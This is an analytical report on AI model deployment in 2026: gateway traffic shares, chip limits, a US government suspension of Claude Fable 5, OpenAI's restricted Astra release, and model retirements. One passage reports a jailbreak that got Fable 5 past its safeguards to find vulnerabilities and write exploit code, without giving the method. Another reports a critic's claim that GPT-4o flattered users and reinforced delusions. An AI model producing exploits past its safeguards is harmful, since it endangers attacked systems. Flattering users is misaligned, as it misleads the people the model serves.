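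Vercel's monthly index shows the same split on a different gateway. In June, open models had 29 per cent of tokens, up from 11 per cent in April, but under 4 per cent of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July they had 36 per cent of tokens and 8.6 per cent of spending. They reached a majority of tokens on one day in August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. That day's share could easily be unusual, and Vercel's monthly spending figures don't cover it.

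Vercel's definitions also affect these numbers. It counts only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open, which leaves out models from Alibaba, Xiaomi and Nvidia. It values every request at the developer's list price, so discounts don't lower its measure of spending.

Open models earn little on Vercel largely because the popular ones are cheap. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost a sixteenth as much per token as the average model. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's models, and they account for nearly all of the July rise in open models' share of spending. Customers evidently will pay more for an open model that can do harder work.

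Requests, tokens and spending are all indirect measures of how many copies are loaded. A request count doesn't reflect how long each request is. A token count includes cached and new text equally, and makes no distinction between a token that uses 16 billion weights and one that uses several times as many. Spending includes each seller's profit margin, so Anthropic's 65 per cent of Vercel's July spending doesn't mean that its models occupied 65 per cent of the chips. Tokens are probably the best guide to how the number of copies of one weight file changes over a few weeks, provided the cached share and the serving software stay about the same. None of the three measures is much use for comparing DeepSeek's copies with Anthropic's.

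### Traffic the gateways don't see

OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it. As Yicai Global points out, that leaves out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps and websites. OpenRouter's rankings also exclude requests that users or apps choose to keep private.

The largest gaps in OpenRouter's data on closed models are direct sales and consumer apps. Aubakirova and colleagues put OpenRouter's volume in late 2025 at over a trillion tokens a day, when OpenAI's API alone handled 8.6 trillion, not counting ChatGPT. OpenRouter's volume then grew 29-fold, from 7.18 trillion tokens a week in November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later, but the whole market need not have grown as much, because some customers must have moved to OpenRouter from other sellers.

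Public rankings leave out V4.1 Flash traffic from DeepSeek's own app, from customers who buy directly from a host, and from companies that run the downloaded file themselves. A bank that keeps V4.1 Flash on its own machines to protect customer data may have several copies loaded all day without any of their tokens appearing in a public ranking. Outsiders can't run closed models this way because they can't obtain the file.

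OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the share of open models in all AI use, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have very large audiences outside it. Gateways also attract customers who compare prices and switch often, and who are the most likely to choose a cheap open model. Vercel's customers, who run production software, still sent 30 per cent of their tokens to Anthropic in July. But OpenRouter's figures leave out self-hosted models, which would lead them to understate the open share, and nobody outside the companies doing it knows how much self-hosting there is.

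### Downloads and fine-tuned models

The most visible public sign of self-hosting is the download count on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights. Researchers and journalists often use it to measure how widely a model has spread. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded series by September 2025 and passed a billion downloads by January 2026, according to BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a second-hand summary that credits some of its figures to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

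Qwen is used less on OpenRouter than its downloads would suggest if they tracked loaded copies. It had 5.4 per cent of requests there in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, under a quarter of DeepSeek's share, and no Qwen model was among the ten most used by tokens in November. Downloads and OpenRouter use cover different people and different months, so both measures may be correct. Many Qwen models are small enough to run on a laptop, and people who run them that way don't need a gateway.

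A large host may need only one download to load hundreds of copies, while an automated test that downloads a small model on every run can add thousands of downloads without keeping a copy loaded for more than a few minutes. Each download also counts the same, whether it is a small model that runs on one laptop chip or a file that takes up almost half the memory of an eight-chip machine.

The second common measure is derivatives, which are new models that people make by training an existing one further on their own data. BestHub reports more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen and says that 63 per cent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese model. It puts Chinese models' share of downloads much lower, at 17.1 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for American models.

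A fine-tuned model has different weights, so loading it adds no copy of the original. It can even reduce the number of copies of the original, if a company replaces plain Qwen with its own version. In the Price equation, derivatives belong to the transmission term. Hendrycks's broad definition of propagation includes derivatives, and by that definition Qwen was probably fitter than DeepSeek's models, with its lead coming from the people who modified it.

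## When demand does not become copies: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

When the developer of a closed model serves less of it than people want, no independent host can serve the rest. In 2026 this happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic ran short of chips in the spring, and in June a US government order led it to withdraw its newest model. Over the summer OpenAI delayed its flagship and then restricted parts of it, because the model had become very good at hacking.

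The formula that turns peak traffic into a number of copies assumes that the operator can load every copy it needs. These cases call for a rule with two more limits:

loaded copies = min( D, H, P )

D is the number of copies needed to serve everyone who wants the model at its current price. H is the number that fit on the chips the operator assigns to the model. P is the number that the law and the developer's safety rules allow, so if only approved customers can use the model, P is the number of copies needed to serve them. The number of copies served rises and falls with demand only while D is the smallest of the three.

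### Anthropic runs short of chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company had planned for "10x growth per year", as VentureBeat reported. Revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. If that figure compounds, usage tripled in three months (80^(1/4) ≈ 2.99), while the plan allowed for a factor of only 1.78. If Anthropic began the year on plan, it would have ended March with about 68 per cent more traffic than it had prepared for. Amodei called the growth "too hard to handle", according to Fortune (2026), and blamed it for the company's "difficulties with compute".

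Subscribers noticed the shortage before Amodei explained it. In late March, Anthropic began counting peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' limits but did not change their total allowance, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026). This was a sensible way to ration because it encouraged people to move work to other hours. It wasn't enough, and by 2 April paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

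The spring shortage resulted partly from Anthropic's deliberate choice not to buy more capacity in advance, which Amodei had explained in February. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could pass $1 trillion by the time a new data centre opened. But Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that if Anthropic bought computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Buying too little loses customers, but buying too much could bankrupt the company, so a cautious developer buys less than its growth trend implies.

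The shortage eased in May, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an existing data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, a rival in AI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is equivalent to about 27,500 eight-chip machines, some 120 times as many as DeepSeek used on an average day in February 2025 to serve V3 and R1. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for most subscribers, dropped the peak-hours penalty for its Pro and Max plans, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. The SpaceX chips were to become available over the following month, so the first of this extra use must have run on capacity Anthropic already had.

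Getting chips at short notice is expensive. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity from this and later agreements is running, likely in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $3.9 billion a month.

Longer contracts raise the ceiling more slowly. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and its deal with Google and Broadcom starts to deliver chips in 2027. It also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Much of the cloud spending is payable "regardless of actual usage", according to Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If demand falls short, Anthropic will be paying for idle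 chips and will have a strong reason to loosen usage limits or cut prices to attract traffic for the copies it can already run.

Anthropic published that prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it could supply. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe that demand exceeds supply, but it can be sued for misleading them, and any subscriber could see the limits and outages.

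During a shortage, usage figures are hard to interpret because they measure only the demand that the developer managed to serve. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent, a third of the second quarter's rate. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* lists several possible causes, including customers who had begun to watch their AI spending and the growth of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Anthropic was also still short of chips, so revenue alone can't show whether growth slowed because customers wanted less or because Anthropic couldn't serve more.

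### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block those that look harmful. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The department used its power to restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology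 through export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government feared that hostile users could use the jailbreak in the same way.

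Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasoning. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The results deserve some caution because Anthropic had just lost its best product. If they are right, the order removed Fable 5 for an ability that models still on sale shared, so in terms of the Price equation, that trait did not cause the difference in copies.

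| Date in 2026 | What happened | What customers could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 12 June | US government issues its order | Opus 4.8 and other Claude models |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | As before, plus Mythos 5 at more than 100 companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | No change until the next day |
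| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5 for up to half of weekly limits on most paid plans |
| 20 July | Anthropic ends its introductory offer | Fable 5 within the plan for higher-priced subscriptions; pay-as-you-go for Pro |

The government first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It took a legal order to bring the number of copies serving customers to zero.

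Demand for Fable 5 almost certainly did not disappear overnight, but for customers P was zero, so D and H made no difference. The weight file stayed in storage, ready for use. Anyone tracking loaded copies from outside would have seen a popular model disappear after three days and return in July. Like a newly released file, it would have had no fitness value for the period of its return. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions what ran on the chips in the meantime. It was probably other Claude models, which many Fable 5 users had switched to.

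Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic's software notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Copies of Opus 4.8's weights therefore serve some of the demand for Fable 5, and that share depends on how strictly Anthropic sets the classifier.

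Once the government had stepped aside, chips became the limit again. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and sell it only at API prices. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the plan to worries about capacity, and the decision to keep the model in subscriptions mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Demand can thus have some effect even when chips are short, because the fear of losing customers leads the developer to assign more chips to the model.

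The compromise still limited use tightly. From 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could use half of their allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic reduced that allowance by a third on the same day, when a period of bonus usage ended, according to The Decoder. Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay API prices. The same division still applied to Fable 5 and its two successors in early December, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Each subscriber also has a small, fixed weekly limit, which Fable models use up faster than other Claude models such as Opus.

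### GPT-6 Astra: a slower and narrower release

OpenAI chose to restrict its model, Astra. On 7 August, before releasing it, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at this level as one that can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold.

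OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that these businesses were to use the head start to fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Customers had GPT-5.6 while they waited, and OpenAI's half-price offer on Sol ran during those weeks. Some of Sol's August traffic may therefore have come from people who would have used Astra if they could.

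Holding back most customers keeps P far below D, but only for a few days. A phased release also gives an operator time to load copies, so OpenAI may have had practical reasons for it as well. Withholding the cyber capabilities lasts longer but probably reduces the number of copies only slightly, because security work is only one of Astra's uses. If OpenAI serves trusted testers and other users from one weight file with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both groups add traffic to the same file.

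Astra's restrictions also conflict with the evolutionary story in one respect, because OpenAI delayed the copies due to Astra's greater ability in one field. The delay was short, though, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

### The developer as its own customer

Developers also run their own models to write code, carry out experiments and test new versions. These copies use the same kinds of chips as the copies that serve customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that power. Tom's Hardware worked out a rough division from the accounts, using its own estimates for free access and research.

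| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |

Anthropic's spending on compute rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, and about 70 per cent of the increase went to training, research and internal use. If paying customers had kept their 44 per cent share, Anthropic would have spent about $3.9 billion on serving them, 65 per cent more than it did. Subscribers ran out of allowance while Anthropic was using most of its computing power for other purposes, so H, the hardware limit, was partly the company's own decision.

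Moving all of it to customers would have been neither possible nor wise. Some research probably runs at night on machines that serve customers by day, as at DeepSeek, so it takes no capacity from them. Anthropic also says that new models drive usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, so using chips to train next year's model should help attract next year's customers.

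The table also shows that revenue tracks copies poorly. Revenue grew 14-fold, but spending on serving only a little more than doubled, falling from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. More efficient software and higher margins account for some of this gap. Tom's Hardware suspects that the chip shortage accounts for some of it too, since Anthropic could not spend money on chips it couldn't get.

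The research total doesn't show how many copies of finished models run inside the company, because much of it pays for training, in which the weights keep changing and the copies are not of a released file. However, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which implies heavy internal use. The Indian Express also reports that in one sample week in July, safety work received 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the part used for "AI-driven" research, presumably work that Claude itself carries out. If the total includes AI-driven research, that research used at most half of it, and possibly much less, because 12 per cent of a larger part would be more than safety work received overall.

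Market share figures don't count internal copies, because a request from an Anthropic engineer to a model inside the company never reaches a gateway. A model can have many loaded copies before it has any customers. OpenAI was using Astra internally in August, when nobody outside the company could buy it.

The number of these copies depends on the developer's own needs. Customers who find a model too expensive go elsewhere, but managers decide which models their staff use and how many chips to give the work. Internal use can also be restricted. In August OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and the June order against Fable 5 applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

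### One model's gain, another's loss

Suppose a developer has 900 machines. Each copy of its older model takes one machine, and each copy of its newer, larger model takes two. Customers need 400 copies of the older model and 150 of the newer, and the remaining 200 machines do research. Then the newer model becomes more popular, and customers need 250 copies of it. The developer keeps the 200 machines on research and moves 100 machines from the older model to the newer. Later, a government order suspends the newer model, and many of its users switch to the older one.

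| Situation | Older model: needed | Older model: loaded | Newer model: needed | Newer model: loaded | Machines for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 400 | 400 | 150 | 150 | 200 |
| Newer model becomes popular | 400 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Government suspends newer model | 600 | 600 | 250 | 0 | 300 |

In the second row, the older model's fitness is 0.75, although demand for it has not changed. The newer model's is only 1.33, although demand for it rose by two thirds. Total demand rises, but the number of loaded copies falls from 550 to 500 because each added copy of the newer model displaces two of the older. The developer could meet all the demand by stopping research, since 400 copies of the older model and 250 of the newer would take exactly 900 machines.

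In the third row, the number of copies of the older model doubles, even though its weights have not changed and the people who just switched to it would rather use something else.

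## Retiring models that users still wanted: GPT-4o, GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini

A chip shortage or a government order can reduce the number of loaded copies of a model people still want, but usually only temporarily. Retirement is meant to be permanent. The developer stops selling the model and unloads its copies, and customers have to switch to something else. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all retired models that people were still using. The timing mostly followed the release of newer models, and usage of the old ones mattered less than the evolutionary account would suggest.

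### GPT-4o leaves in stages

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users found GPT-5's answers colder and asked for the old model back, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). The Japanese site ASCII.jp reports that they campaigned in several countries under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

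On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said it had brought GPT-4o back the previous summer because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

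If the 0.1 per cent covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of those people could not have chosen GPT-4o, because free users had lost it months earlier. If, say, one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. The figure is also a share of people, not of usage, and the people who campaigned for GPT-4o probably talked to it more than the average subscriber did. Even so, 2 per cent is a small share, and OpenAI is probably right that few people still used the model.

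OpenAI withdrew the model over 17 months, from one group of customers after another.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could still use GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Removed it from ChatGPT | API customers |
| Soon afterwards | Restored it for subscribers | Paying subscribers and API customers |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT | Organisations using it in custom GPTs, and API customers |
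| 3 April 2026 | Ended the exception for custom GPTs | API customers |
| 23 October 2026 | Shut down the first API version | API customers on two later versions |
| 14 January 2027 | Due to shut down the last two versions | At most, customers who pay for dedicated capacity |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up with its own instructions. The April date comes from OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the January 2027 date from OpenAI's API schedule. The evidence for October is less direct. *Nothing Lasts Forever*, in the newsletter AI Central, gives 23 October as the shutdown date for OpenAI's older GPT-4 versions. By mid-November, the API schedule listed only the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o as awaiting shutdown, not the first one from May 2024.

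"GPT-4o" names several weight files. Besides the dated versions, OpenAI sold API access to the version that ran in ChatGPT. It ended that access in February 2026 too, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Developers could still buy access to GPT-4o after that, but probably not to the version the campaigners were used to.

Some of the campaigners then asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, which would have let other hosts keep the model in service, as they did with the September version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenAI has not published them. If it did, it would permanently lose control of them, because it could not recall them or make other hosts use its safeguards.

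OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 is one of the few cases where users' attachment to how a model answers clearly led a company to serve more copies of it. VentureBeat reports the argument of a critic, whom it names as Terre, that this attachment was itself the problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings of its answers. In Terre's view, this made it flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, and the movement to save it showed how well it catered to what people liked. Hendrycks has a similar worry, predicting that selection will favour traits that are bad for people. But in ChatGPT, users' attachment kept more copies of GPT-4o running for only six months before OpenAI overrode it.

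OpenAI says the complaints "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got a warmer personality and settings for how friendly their answers should be. As the number of GPT-4o copies fell, its warmth, one of its most popular features, spread to models with far more users. Under Hendrycks's broad definition of propagation, that counts as a success for GPT-4o.

### GPT-5.6 and the two-generation rule

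OpenAI announced the next contested retirement in late November 2026. It plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol, launched on 9 July, from ChatGPT's main chat on 23 December, and to remove both Sol and Terra from the Work and Codex modes the same day, after five and a half months in the app. GPT-6.2 Sol will become the default.

OpenAI said it will "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back" because this "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*.

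The rule depends on a model's age, whereas OpenAI's earlier notices had mentioned how much a model was used. OpenAI cited the 0.1 per cent figure to justify retiring GPT-4o, and in May its *Model Release Notes* described o3 and GPT-4.5 as models with "limited usage". By then only paying users could reach those two, through a settings menu, so OpenAI was partly responsible for their low use.

It isn't clear what OpenAI counts as a generation. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT when GPT-5.2 was current, which fits the rule if every numbered version counts. GPT-5.5 also fits. According to Doroshenko's *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*, OpenAI released it on 23 April and scheduled its retirement for 14 October, about six weeks after GPT-6 began to roll out. But GPT-5.6 is three versions behind GPT-6.2, with GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in between.

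If the rule holds even roughly, the pace of releases determines how long a model stays in ChatGPT. The last five versions came out on 23 April, 9 July, 3 September, 29 September and 17 November, with the later dates taken from *OpenAI API models* on endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support. The average gap is 52 days, so at that pace a model is two generations old after about three and a half months, however many people are using it.

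Infobae reports hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6. Some users complained that GPT-6 summarises too much and loses nuance, and one told OpenAI they would cancel their Pro subscription. Another called GPT-5.6 Sol the only usable model for cybersecurity research. That complaint may have little to do with the weights, because OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, and similar safeguards could easily make GPT-6.2 Sol less useful for the same work.

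Hundreds of posts show that some people feel strongly, but a service as large as ChatGPT could get that many from a tiny fraction of its users. OpenAI has published no usage figure for GPT-5.6 comparable to the 0.1 per cent it gave for GPT-4o. The only public traffic figures, from gateways such as OpenRouter, cover API customers, who are not losing the model yet. OpenAI's API schedule of mid-November sets no end date for GPT-5.6. The company promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or legal reasons require a faster shutdown, so the API copies should stay until at least May 2027.

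OpenAI has not always kept this promise. On 14 October it gave notice that it would shut down the last GPT-4o versions on 14 January, three months later. It gave no reason in the schedule for the shorter notice.

### What a retirement saves

The developers' main argument is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. *Anthropic models*, a directory of the Claude family, lists four as active and nine as older but not yet retired, so Anthropic may have 13 to keep available. An OpenAI email to developers, reposted on the company's forum as *Deprecation notice*, gives reliability and a simpler choice of models as the reasons for OpenAI's 2026 shutdowns.

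How many chips a retirement frees depends on the old model's traffic, because users who switch need copies of the successor. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each copy handles 2,800 tokens per second at the planned utilisation, and that the operator keeps at least 12 copies of every model, spread over several regions. Suppose also that the successor is already running, that copies of both models are the same size, and that all of the old model's users move to the successor.

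| Old model's situation | Copies of old model | Extra copies of successor | Copies saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak of 500 tokens per second | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Peak of 90,000 tokens per second | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same peak, successor handles 25 per cent more per copy | 33 | 26 | 7 |
| Same peak, successor handles half as much per copy | 33 | 65 | −32 |

Retiring a model that hardly anyone uses frees nearly all of its chips, but retiring a popular one frees almost none unless its successor needs less computing power to serve the same users. If the successor needs more, retirement can even increase the number of chips needed. OpenAI's argument that retiring models frees computing power is therefore strongest for models with few remaining users, such as GPT-4o in its last months.

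How much computing OpenAI saves by retiring GPT-5.6 depends on how efficient the new model is. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20 after its August price cut. If prices roughly follow the cost of serving, the new Sol needs about half as much computing per token, and moving users to it would free a lot of chips. OpenAI may also have accepted a thinner margin, which would make the saving smaller.

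Anthropic's claim that cost grows linearly with the number of models served looks right when each model needs its own machines, since every additional model adds its minimum number of copies. Alibaba got around this by letting little-used models take turns on the same chips, but the largest of those models needed only four chips. Switching is much harder for a model that spans several machines, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do, so the method may not work for the biggest Claude or GPT models. Each old model also adds labor costs, because engineers have to keep it working with new software and safeguards.

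ASCII.jp reports that one proposal on Reddit is a separate menu for old models, with a usage limit or an extra fee. If each of the 12 copies takes a machine with eight chips, and a chip rents for $2 an hour, keeping them loaded for a 730-hour month costs 12 × 8 × 2 × 730, or about $140,000. That would be covered by 14,000 people paying $10 a month. Larger copies or more regions would cost more, but ChatGPT has so many users that a dedicated minority could probably pay for its own model.

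Keeping an old model running is harder to justify when chips are scarce, because the operator gives up other uses of the machines that may be worth far more than their rent.

### A file with no loaded copies

Keeping the weight file of a retired model costs very little. Even one of 300 gigabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and called the step small and cheap. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use and to keep the transcript, but it did not promise to act on the answers.

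A preserved model has a fitness of zero in the period when its owner stops serving the last copy. After that it has no fitness value, like Fable 5 during its suspension. The owner can load the model again, but demand cannot bring it back directly.

Loading a retired model again may take some work. Under a LessWrong post on the promise, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggested that Anthropic restart old models from time to time. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them full-time and few of the benefits. The first reader answered that most of the expense is computing for millions of users, so a run once a month would cost almost nothing unless the software the old model needs is hard to reinstall. The table above supports the first reader on the chips needed, but the software is a real obstacle, and it gets worse with age because serving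 programs and chips change every year.

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, almost two years after its release, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and to API customers who ask, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of the model and because it was interesting to study. Copies of the retired model therefore stay loaded because of its character, although Anthropic's staff made that choice and the number of copies is probably close to the minimum. Anthropic made no such commitment for its other models.

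OpenAI's schedule contains no promise to keep weights. It does offer some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which OpenAI can provide only if it still has the weights. Amazon and Google also run Claude models on their clouds and set their own retirement dates for them, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A model maker's retirement date therefore applies only to the copies it serves itself, and other companies may keep serving the model for months longer.

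### Where the traffic goes

According to TecAdmin, software that still requests GPT-5 through OpenAI's API after 11 December will get an error. Its developers will have to choose a replacement. OpenAI recommends one for each model it retires, but developers don't have to use it.

The choice of replacement can change a customer's bill considerably. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini, which cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, with GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1 and $5. A customer that sends ten million input tokens and receives one million output tokens a day paid $4.50 a day for GPT-5 mini and would pay $15 for Terra. GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, would cost $1.50. Faced with such a price rise, many customers will test Luna or a rival's model before switching to Terra, so at least some of the traffic will move to Terra only if it compares well.

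Since 1 December, Google's Gemini API has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it charges the new models' rates, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that copies Google's announcements. The switch may break some programs because the newer models handle certain settings and tool calls differently. On Google's separate cloud service, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

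Rerouting makes the successor look more popular with customers than it is. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 loaded copies in November and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 200, and that each copy of either model handles the same traffic. In December, customers who chose 3.8 Flash themselves add enough traffic for ten more copies, and requests that Google reroutes from 2.5 Pro add enough for 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash then has 310 copies and a fitness of 1.55. Without the rerouting, its fitness would have been 1.05.

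Customers can still leave. If a third of the redirected requests were gone by January, that would be fair evidence that people preferred the old model or disliked the new price. But many firms seldom review which model their software uses, so inertia now keeps their requests on the successor, as it once kept them on the old model.

Google also reduced the demand for Gemini 2.5 before it withdrew the models. On 18 September it closed them to anyone who had not actively used them before, explaining in its changelog that it wanted enough capacity for old and new applications. It added that the models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November, less than seven weeks later. With no new customers allowed, use was almost certain to fall, and the number of copies could fall with it even if no customer had become dissatisfied.

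Not all existing customers were ready to switch models. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, one user says that founders, teams and copywriters rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another bought a subscription only to use it. One objection is more about money than quality, because the 2.5 models could search the web on the free plan and the newer ones could not.

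### How long models stay in service

The three companies publish enough dates to compare how long their models stay in service, and the table combines these with release dates. The API column measures the time until the developer stops using that model to answer requests, whether later requests return an error or go to another model. Some of these end dates are in the future.

| Model | Released | Time in ChatGPT | Time in the developer's API |
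| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 21 months | 32 months for the last versions |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 4 months | 17 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Under 6 months | No end date |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 5½ months | No end date |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | – | 22 months, then on request |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | – | About 12 months |
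| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | – | 14 months (tentative) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | – | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | – | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | – | Under 5 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | – | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | – | 9 weeks |

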